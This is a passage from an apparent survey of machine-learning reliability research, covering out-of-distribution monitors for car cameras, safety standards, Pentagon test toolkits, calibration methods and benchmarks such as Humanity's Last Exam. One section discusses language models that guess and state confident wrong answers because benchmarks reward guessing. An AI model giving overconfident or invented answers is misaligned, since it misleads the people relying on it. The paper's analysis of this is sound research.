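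Hashemi and colleagues used 500 training images from Cityscapes to set the ranges and 100 more for calibration. They monitored two of the network's last layers. The table shows how many of the 100 images in each group set off an alarm. The attacks are adversarial changes to the images, calculated from the network's gradients.

| Images | Alarms, last activation layer | Alarms, last normalisation layer |
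|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, either strength | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| Attack, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| KITTI street scenes | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 street scenes (Audi's own) | 100 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is close to the expected 5%, and the monitor reliably catches strong noise. However, it flagged only 7 to 9 in 100 images with the weakest noise, which already caused PolyYolo to miss many objects. Hashemi and colleagues considered this less critical because the network still found large objects, but a carmaker might disagree, since a small object may be a distant pedestrian.

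The perfect scores on KITTI and A2D2 are also hard to interpret. KITTI, like Cityscapes, shows a German city filmed from a car. The study counts every alarm on KITTI as correct but does not measure whether PolyYolo did badly on its images. If PolyYolo did well, the monitor was reacting to a harmless difference, perhaps in the camera, and a carmaker that changed its camera supplier could get an alarm on every frame.

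The study's noise code is based on the work of Michaelis and colleagues, who had adapted the ImageNet-C corruptions for object detectors. The study also explains why Audi's team could not directly apply MaxLogit, the detector that uses a classifier's largest logit. MaxLogit needs a class for every image or every pixel, whereas an object detector leaves much of the image without any meaningful class. The team suggested adapting MaxLogit and comparing the two methods in future work.

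### Ibeo's check on single objects

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that checks objects one at a time. A classifier trained only on road users might confidently label a deer as a car, and the monitor is meant to catch that mistake. Nitsch worked at Ibeo, whose main product was lidar, but the experiments used camera images cropped to a single object.

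The method has two parts. During training, a second network generates artificial images near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over them. This resembles outlier exposure, except that nobody has to collect unusual photographs. After training, the engineers compute the average logits μ_c of each class c. In use, the monitor compares the logits z of a new object with the average for its predicted class:

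cosine similarity = (z · μ_c) / (|z| |μ_c|).

The result is 1 if the two sets of logits have the same proportions, and lower if they differ. Suppose the classes are car, truck and cyclist, and cars have average logits of 9, 1 and 0. An image of a deer gets 9, 6 and 5. Softmax gives "car" a probability of 94%, but the cosine similarity is only 0.81. A typical car would score close to 1, so a threshold between those two scores would flag the deer.

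The researchers trained classifiers on KITTI, with four classes, and on nuScenes, with ten. They used the ImageNet test set for unfamiliar images. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, once with normal objects as the class to detect and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Training data and method | Score | Finding normal objects (%) | Finding unfamiliar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
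| KITTI, ordinary | Softmax | 62.1 | 86.4 |
| KITTI, ordinary | Cosine | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| KITTI, with generated images | Softmax | 79.0 | 94.7 |
| KITTI, with generated images | Cosine | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| nuScenes, with generated images | Softmax | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| nuScenes, with generated images | Cosine | 91.5 | 87.9 |

Cosine similarity was much better at finding normal objects, but softmax was somewhat better at finding unfamiliar ones in most of these comparisons. Nitsch and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some of the ImageNet photographs show cars and other familiar objects. They prefer cosine similarity overall, which is reasonable for a car that would otherwise brake for ordinary traffic. A company more worried about missed anomalies could choose softmax based on the same results.

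Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to estimate uncertainty, runs the network many times with random neurons switched off. The comparison used 100 runs per object, which is too slow for a car. Cosine similarity needs only one run and did better on most measures.

ImageNet photographs are a fairly easy test, because most look nothing like traffic. The study also includes two harder examples. Both scores marked a "beer bike", a pedal-powered bar on wheels, as unfamiliar. Only cosine similarity marked a Viennese horse-drawn carriage as unfamiliar, while softmax classified it as a car. Two photographs are too few to show how often the monitor would succeed.

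A monitor for single objects also depends on another component to find them. If the car's detector draws no box around a tyre lying on the road, the monitor never receives it. Nitsch and colleagues mention such a tyre when describing another use of their method, picking rare scenes out of recorded drives to add to the training data. That use needs no fallback, and mistakes are far less serious.

### Monitoring whole scenes with pretrained models

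A monitor that examines the whole image avoids the missing-box problem. Keser, Orhan and colleagues built one at Continental, whose car-parts business has since become a separate company, AUMOVIO, and described it in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The monitor uses a large pretrained vision model, not the car's own network, to turn each camera image into a list of features. It therefore suits a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier and can't inspect the internals.

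The monitor then estimates how common the new image's features are in the training data. The method that worked best, a normalizing flow, learns a reversible function g that reshapes the training features f into a standard bell curve. The density of a new image is

p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|,

where N is the density of the bell curve and the second factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space. Take a single feature with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The function g(f) = (f − 10)/2 turns a value of 14 into 2, where the bell curve's density is 0.054. Since g halves all distances, the density at 14 is half of that, or 0.027. The flow does the same with hundreds of features whose distribution is far less regular.

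The table compares this monitor with some established detectors, all used on systems trained on Cityscapes. The figures are AUROC, so random guessing would score 50%. GradNorm is a detector based on the network's gradients.

| Method | Real obstacles on the road (%) | Objects inserted by software (%) | Simulated fog (%) | Simulated rain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
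| MaxLogit | 56 | 56 | 63 | 62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68 | 49 | 57 | 42 |
| GradNorm | 80 | 45 | 98 | 99 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), simpler density model | 90 | 89 | 85 | 85 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The energy score, which several software libraries offer, was no better than guessing on any of the four sets, but the setting was harder than the one it was designed for. The established detectors ran on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and a small obstacle covers few pixels. The best monitor also had a larger and more modern network. When both used a ResNet-50, the pretrained model was still far better at detecting new objects, while GradNorm was better at detecting fog and rain.

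Real weather was harder to detect than simulated weather. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the best monitor caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about 35% of those taken in real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the real images showed wet surroundings and no drops on the camera. The monitor also caught every image with thick simulated fog but missed 36% of those with thin fog.

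The researchers then tested whether the alarms predict mistakes, which Audi's study had left open. They took segmentation networks trained on German streets, applied them to Indian ones, and discarded the images that the monitor rated least familiar. For a ResNet-50, the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, rose from 43.6% on all images to 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter.

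The ranking is therefore informative about errors. But the gain of 5.8 points came from discarding three-quarters of the images, and a car can't ignore most of what it sees. At the usual threshold, the same monitor would reject almost every Indian image, so it would indicate that the car was in the wrong country but not which scenes were most dangerous. In a conference poster on this research, Keser and colleagues list safe states and handover to a driver as future work.

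None of the three studies tested a fallback or reported use in a production vehicle. They are evidence of research inside the industry, which is weaker than evidence of documented use in a product.

### Safety cases and standards

Before a company deploys a safety-critical system, it usually has to make a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that OOD detection matters here because a safety case applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the company designed the system. If a car leaves its ODD and its systems don't detect this, the argument no longer holds.

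The ODD differs from the training data, as their example of road signs shows. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn the sign. Because of how the developers trained it, the network may also fail to learn a sign that the training images include. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. It would probably accept the third sign as normal, so the company has to find that gap by testing.

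Hodge and colleagues also argue that a company should plan in advance how to respond to alarms, including the immediate action, an assessment of the alarm's impact, and the steps to fix the cause. The monitoring studies mostly don't cover what to do after an alarm. The safety case must also include evidence that the system will stay safe in service, and a log of alarms could supply some of it.

ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking down, calls the underlying problem a functional insufficiency. Schotschneider and colleagues quote its definition as "an insufficiency inherent in the system that may lead to hazards". A network that mistakes a carriage for a car fits this definition, but the definition doesn't by itself require an OOD detector or any other method. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

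In a series of concept papers on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within specified operating limits. This is close to the purpose of a runtime monitor, but EASA does not specify an algorithm. EASA also worked with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of aircraft vision systems, on two reports about assuring neural networks, published in 2020 and 2021.

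### JATIC: the Pentagon's shared test tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In its August 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, CDAO described JATIC's aim as a set of compatible tools for rigorous testing of AI models, and warned that data drift would degrade systems after deployment. That November the office asked companies for prototypes, starting with image classification and object detection, as Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*.

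According to *CDAO JATIC*, by the software company Kitware, defence programmes had been building their own test tools, with little guarantee that the tools were mature or worked together. JATIC addressed this problem, and Kitware develops the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) for it. A second toolkit, DataEval, covers drift and OOD detection. Both are open source, so a carmaker could use them too.

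### DataEval: drift and unfamiliar images

DataEval's *Distribution Shift* distinguishes drift detection, which tests whether a whole batch of new images differs from the training data, from OOD detection, which scores each image separately. A defence team needs both, because drift detection may miss a handful of strange images in a batch of thousands.

DataEval offers mostly classical statistics for detecting drift. Its standard starting point is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training images are darker than some level, and 70% of this week's are, the gap is at least 40 percentage points. Other tests are more sensitive to rare extremes or to small changes spread across the data. Another option is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If its AUROC stays near 50%, there is no detectable drift.

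Large batches can make such tests too sensitive. One of DataEval's tests compares average reconstruction errors, and its score is

z = (average error on new images − average error on reference images) / (σ/√n),

where σ is the usual spread of the errors and n is the number of images. With 10,000 images, a negligible shift of 0.05σ gives a z of 5, which would set off an alarm. DataEval therefore never lets n exceed 75. The same shift then gives a z of 0.43, and only shifts of about 0.2σ or more count as drift.

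For single images, DataEval describes three detectors:

- A reconstruction detector trains a network to compress and rebuild normal images. It flags images that the network rebuilds badly, and can show which part of the picture caused the error.
- A nearest-neighbour detector works on features from an existing model and needs no training of its own.
- A domain classifier repeatedly learns to separate reference images from new ones, and flags the new images that it can tell apart most consistently.

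An earlier page, DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, covers only the reconstruction and nearest-neighbour detectors.

The description omits the safety researchers' best-known methods: maximum softmax probability, the energy score computed from logits, and outlier exposure. One of its options computes a different quantity, also called "energy", from the density of a network's internal features. The method most similar to maximum softmax probability is a drift test that tracks how uncertain a classifier's predictions are across a batch. According to DataEval, this test misses shifts on which the classifier is confidently wrong. The page cites general work on statistics, drift and anomaly detection, but nothing by Hendrycks or his colleagues.

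DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* shows how hard it is for these detectors to flag near-OOD images. The detectors learn from handwritten digits 0 to 7 and then must identify 8s and 9s as out-of-distribution.

| Detector | Normal digits flagged (%) | Unseen digits flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 4.8 | 37.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | 4.2 | 21.8 |
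| Autoencoder | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| Autoencoder with density model | 5.7 | 16.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The best of these missed almost two-thirds of the unseen digits. The variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compression, flagged normal digits more often than unseen ones, so it did worse than random guessing. The networks were small and trained for only three passes through the data, and according to the tutorial, a good pretrained model would probably do much better. But a test engineer who copied the example code without checking its results would have very little protection against unfamiliar inputs.

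### The Natural Robustness Toolkit: damaged images with a physical cause

NRTK tests how well a vision model performs on degraded images. It draws explicitly on the safety researchers' work, as the first reference in its *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* is the ImageNet-C paper. The idea also comes partly from vehicle testing. *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), from a team that validated autonomous systems at the robotics centre NREC, reported that simple blur or haze could expose catastrophic failures in systems that detect people.

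Unlike ImageNet-C, NRTK models the camera. Engineers can change the focal length, the aperture or the size of the sensor's pixels, and the software calculates the image from the physics of light and sensors. An engineer designing a drone could compare two lenses before buying either. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches NRTK's functions to conditions in the field. The last column of the table adds the closest ImageNet-C corruption.

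| Condition | NRTK function | Closest ImageNet-C corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mist, fog or snow | Haze | Fog, snow |
| Vibration | Jitter | Motion blur |
| Poor focus | Defocus | Defocus blur |
| Too much or too little light | Brightness | Brightness |
| Water droplets on the lens | Water droplets | Spatter (one of the four extras) |
| Air turbulence | Turbulence | None |
| Clouds, shadows, glare | None listed | None |

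The NRTK index also lists random rotation, shifting and cropping, which Laugros and colleagues had criticised ImageNet-C for leaving out. The index lists no dedicated function for frost or elastic stretching, but users can add other alterations from the Albumentations library.

NRTK also plots accuracy against the strength of each degradation, whereas ImageNet-C averages everything into one mCE. If a detector works well up to a certain amount of vibration and then fails, the curve shows engineers which limit to respect, while an average would hide the sudden drop. NRTK's documentation advises them to decide before testing how large a loss of accuracy would matter. A two-point drop may be acceptable for counting vehicles but not for identifying threats.

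It is still uncertain whether these simulated images predict real failures. According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the developers had verified by February 2026 that the software worked as designed, but were still collecting real degraded images to check its realism. They describe the results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and advise against using the toolkit for regulatory certification or as the only validation of a model. One limitation is that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce what happens when both occur at once. This caution is sensible because artificial corruptions have poorly predicted the effects of some natural shifts.

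### How far the defence tools have spread

Both toolkits are still being developed. NRTK (2026) reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and meets the first of JATIC's maturity levels. DataEval (2026) reached version 1.1.0 in August 2026. Both acknowledge CDAO funding, and CDAO lists JATIC among its resources for people who test AI.

There is less evidence of use. NRTK's developers say they get feedback from test engineers who use it in their work, and they have applied it to non-public aerial and maritime images. Kitware wrote that a further $2.2 million award, for NRTK and a companion toolkit, would help move the tools into more operational settings and increase adoption across the department. It did not name any weapon, vehicle or other fielded system that had passed or failed a test with them. Both toolkits carry a notice that their contents don't necessarily represent official policy, so the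 funding alone doesn't show that a defence programme uses them.

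## Calibration: from temperature scaling to the stated confidence of language models

An out-of-distribution detector can work well as long as its scores put inputs in the right order, but some decisions require an accurate probability. If an advertiser values a click at $1, showing an ad with a 25% chance of a click is worth 25 cents. A model that predicts a 35% chance makes the advertiser overpay by 10 cents each time the ad is shown, even if it ranks every ad correctly.

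Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and that a diagnosis system should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Both rules fail if the network is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time.

### Measuring the gap

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

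P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

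RMS error = √[Σ (n_b/n) · (acc_b − conf_b)²].

Suppose the carmaker's classifier labels 100 signs. On 60 of them its average confidence is 95%, and it gets 54 right, or 90%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 70%, and it gets 20 right, or 50%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points. ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11%, and the RMS error is √(0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 400), or about 13%. The RMS error is higher because squaring gives more weight to the large gap.

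A low score on either measure doesn't make a classifier's confidence useful. This one gets 74 of 100 signs right, so it could reach zero calibration error by giving every answer a confidence of 74%, but that wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about ECE and therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened.

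### Accurate but overconfident networks

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that this was no longer true of newer, deeper networks. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9% on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%.

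The likely cause is the usual training loss, −ln of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training can lower the loss only by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, because the network's probability estimates were getting worse. Calibration also tended to be worse in wider networks and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved causation.

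### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a finished network with one number. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If a two-class network gives logits of 2 and 0, its confidence is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. With T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 73%. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network still picks the same class and its accuracy stays the same.

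To find T, engineers choose the value that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on, which takes a fraction of a second. If the logits were 2 and 0 on every example and the network was right on 73% of them, the best temperature would be 2.

The table gives ECE before and after correction. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant for each class.

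| Task and network | Uncorrected (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Histogram binning (%) | Matrix scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | Did not converge |
| Newsgroup posts | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Reuters news | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Matrix scaling did badly on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. A simpler method, which fits a separate factor for each class, ended up with nearly the same factor for all of them. The networks' overconfidence was apparently uniform enough for one number to correct most of it.

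### Calibration after a distribution shift

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to fit T come from the same distribution as the images the network later classifies. Suppose the carmaker fits a temperature of 2 in clear weather, when the network is right 73% of the time. In fog its accuracy falls to 55%, but its logits are still 2 and 0, so it still reports 73% confidence, which is 18 points too high. A temperature of about 10 would correct this, but the network would then report only 55% confidence in clear weather.

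Ovadia and colleagues, at Google Research and DeepMind, measured how much this matters. They corrupted images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's programs, using 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on 37 million online ads from the company Criteo, then replaced some of the data's categories with random ones to roughly imitate how categories appear and disappear over time. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset. "Dropout" in the table means Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the predictions from many runs of one network.

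| Shifted data | Uncorrected (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Dropout (%) | Deep ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Ad clicks | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling still helped on most corrupted images, but less as the corruption got worse. On the worst quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, ECE after scaling was 18% or more. On the ad data, applying it to the click model beforehand made the model's predictions worse once the data shifted.

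The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design but start training from different random weights. On a clear stop sign they mostly agree, so their average probability stays high. On a foggy one, three networks may give "stop" 95%, 60% and 25%, and their average, 60%, is lower than the most confident network's 95%. A single network twice as wide showed no such benefit, so size alone did not explain the improvement. Ensembles were the best method overall. On the ad data their ECE was no better than the uncorrected model's, though they ranked ads better and had better Brier scores for most strengths of shift.

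The ensemble that Ovadia and colleagues used had ten networks, so it needed ten times the computation and storage of one, although five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling adds almost nothing to either. AugMix, which kept calibration error nearly level as images got worse, needs extra computation only during training, so it may suit a car better than an ensemble does.

None of these methods replaces an out-of-distribution detector. In another experiment, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also tested on DNA from 60 classes they had not been trained on, so every answer they could give for those classes was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

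### Where the methods came from

Temperature scaling did not come from researchers who were mainly concerned with AI safety. Guo and colleagues adapted it from Platt scaling, a 1999 method, with funding from the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research. The Brier score comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. The safety researchers' contribution is easier to see in tests of calibration. Ovadia and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the need for robustness to distribution shift, and their image tests use the ImageNet-C corruptions. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, one of Ovadia's coauthors, had helped create deep ensembles.

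Temperature scaling is very easy to adopt. Guo and colleagues implemented it as one multiplication between the logits and the softmax, and published their code. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) calls it "popular and widely adopted", and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), which extends it to data from several domains, calls it widely used. These descriptions are better evidence of what researchers do than of what companies do. More recently, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studied the method's mathematical properties.

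Microsoft's rescaling of chatbot scores may or may not be temperature scaling. Temperature scaling in products is hard to detect from outside, because a company can build the temperature into its model's last layer without changing any of the model's answers.

### Base models and chat models

A language model can express confidence through the probability it assigns to each possible continuation of a text, or by writing a number when a user asks how sure it is. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the first kind of confidence directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D.

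OpenAI did this in its 2023 GPT-4 report for both the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the version after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two charts. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency across dozens of models from that period, with RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. GPT-4 and the others are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well calibrated today's models are.

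Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If the responses that a model rates as likely, taken together, appear more often in its output than in real text, scaling their probabilities down by one common factor would reduce the training loss. A flexible enough model should therefore learn that correction during training, whereas temperature scaling makes a similar one afterwards. The argument concerns the loss on text in general, so it does not cover a network that has nearly memorised its training examples, as Guo and colleagues' classifiers had.

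Calibration of this kind doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which a model has to tell valid statements from plausible errors, with half of each. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

where the error rate on the left is how often the base model generates errors, V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If the training text never mentions the date, the model can only guess on the test, and the bound becomes high unless δ is large. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

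A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

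Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain inputs, turned into an exam.

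Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under ordinary grading, it scores 70 on average if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the 30 wrong guesses lower its score from 70 to −20, while abstaining still scores 60.

Some exams for people have long worked like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such targets to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if a dozen other tests still rewarded guessing. Testers could then check whether a model abstains more as the target rises, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

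Guessing raises scores as a matter of arithmetic, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers' pursuit of those scores. That is an empirical question, and the paper answers it with an argument rather than an experiment. The 50%, 75% and 90% targets are also somewhat arbitrary. A hospital would need a different target from a trivia app, though Kalai and colleagues reply that an arbitrary target works as long as the instructions state it.

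### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, measures calibration separately. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded, and the data company Scale AI built it from 2,500 expert questions in more than a hundred subjects. The researchers prompt the model to give its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model judges whether the answer matches the correct one. The researchers then compute the RMS calibration error with a method from the PixMix paper, so the measure comes directly from the safety researchers' earlier work on images.

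| Model | RMS calibration error (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | 87 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 73 | 8.5 |

GPT-4o's figures are what a model would get if it claimed about 92% confidence on every question and was right on fewer than 3%.

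The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models failed. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence will get about 100 wrong. A benchmark made of only those questions would show 0% accuracy at 90% confidence, a calibration error of 90%. The table therefore shows that these models did not recognise very hard questions as hard, but they may have been less overconfident on ordinary ones.

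The figures are also out of date. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% accuracy, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". The introduction to Scale AI's leaderboard page *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* says frontier models are systematically overconfident, but it also says their accuracy is low, which is no longer true.

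Higher accuracy automatically reduces an overconfident model's calibration error. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy and about 26% at Fable's. That drop would not show that the model had become better at recognising its own mistakes.

Wrong answer keys matter more as accuracy rises. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, examines how faulty questions bias the reported accuracy and calibration. It cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. If 10% of all the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and with complete certainty would score 90% for accuracy and have a measured calibration error of 10%.

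*GRACE* (2025) instead compares models with people. Each question is a series of clues, and the score depends on whether the model is right and how confident it is after each clue. Confident mistakes count most when few people have found the answer yet. This is a reasonable way to weight mistakes, but it doesn't strictly measure calibration, because the score also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, even though a model that is right on 30% of its 30%-confidence answers is perfectly calibrated.

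### Which measures track general ability

A company can present a better calibration or robustness score as progress on safety when its model has only become more capable. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, call this safetywashing and studied which measures allow it. For language models, they combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety measure across 26 chat models. For vision models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. For calibration, they compared each measure with accuracy on the same test, which for language models was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

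In the table, higher scores always mean safer models, so a positive correlation means more capable models score better. PGD is an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to an image's pixels to mislead the network, and AdvGLUE is a set of language tasks altered with typos and paraphrases.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability or accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Brier score, language | 95.5 |
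| Brier score, vision | 98.5 |
| RMS calibration error, language | 20.1 |
| RMS calibration error, vision | 15.2 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9 |
| Resistance to PGD | −41.8 |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low.

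The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that depends largely on accuracy. For the confidence c in the top answer and the accuracy a at that confidence, it is the average of

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always claims 99% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. The first has a Brier score of 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, and the second has a score of 0 + 0.24. Lower is better, so the Brier score favours the overconfident model. The RMS calibration error is 9% for the first and 0% for the second, so it correctly favours the second. The Brier score is still useful for comparing corrections to the same model that leave its accuracy unchanged, such as temperature scaling.

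The result for ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that fooled a ResNet-50, means the test no longer measured much beyond ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues also note that early research on corruptions proposed measures that control for general ability, and that later researchers came to use them less. One such measure is relative mCE, which subtracts a network's errors on clean images. Most of the company papers that report ImageNet-C leave it out.

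These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the study did not cover out-of-distribution detection. A low correlation does not make a test good, since random scores would have one too. A property with a high correlation is no less useful to a carmaker, but funders and researchers have less reason to work on it because larger models will probably solve the problem anyway.

The low correlation for RMS calibration error also depends on the test. Across the eight models in the Humanity's Last Exam table, the rank correlation between accuracy and good calibration is 88%, though eight models is a very small sample and two of them answered only the text questions. The correlation is high because when every model's stated confidence is roughly 90%, the calibration error is close to 90% minus the accuracy. On a test like that, a developer who reports a lower calibration error should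 also report how often the model's confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong.

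## What practitioners monitor in live systems

Product documents show what some companies have built, but not how common such safeguards are. In several surveys, people who run machine learning systems described what they monitor after launch. Most answers concern statistics over many inputs, such as the daily share of positive predictions. The surveys contain little evidence that teams give each input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, but the samples were small and the questions rarely covered particular methods.

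### One input or a whole stream

DataEval offers both OOD detection for single inputs and drift detection for whole batches, which are useful at different times. In the carmaker's system, an OOD detector could stop a car from treating a pizza advertisement as an instruction. An engineer could use a drift monitor to find out that this month's images are darker than last month's, but usually after the cars have already acted on them.

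Drift takes several forms. If a shop's customers get younger, the inputs to its sales model change, which is feature drift. If the model starts to predict higher sales, that is prediction drift. If customers of the same age now buy less than before, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is concept drift. A team can measure feature drift and prediction drift without knowing actual sales, but the model may stay accurate through both. The team needs actual sales figures to confirm concept drift.

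### How many teams monitor their models

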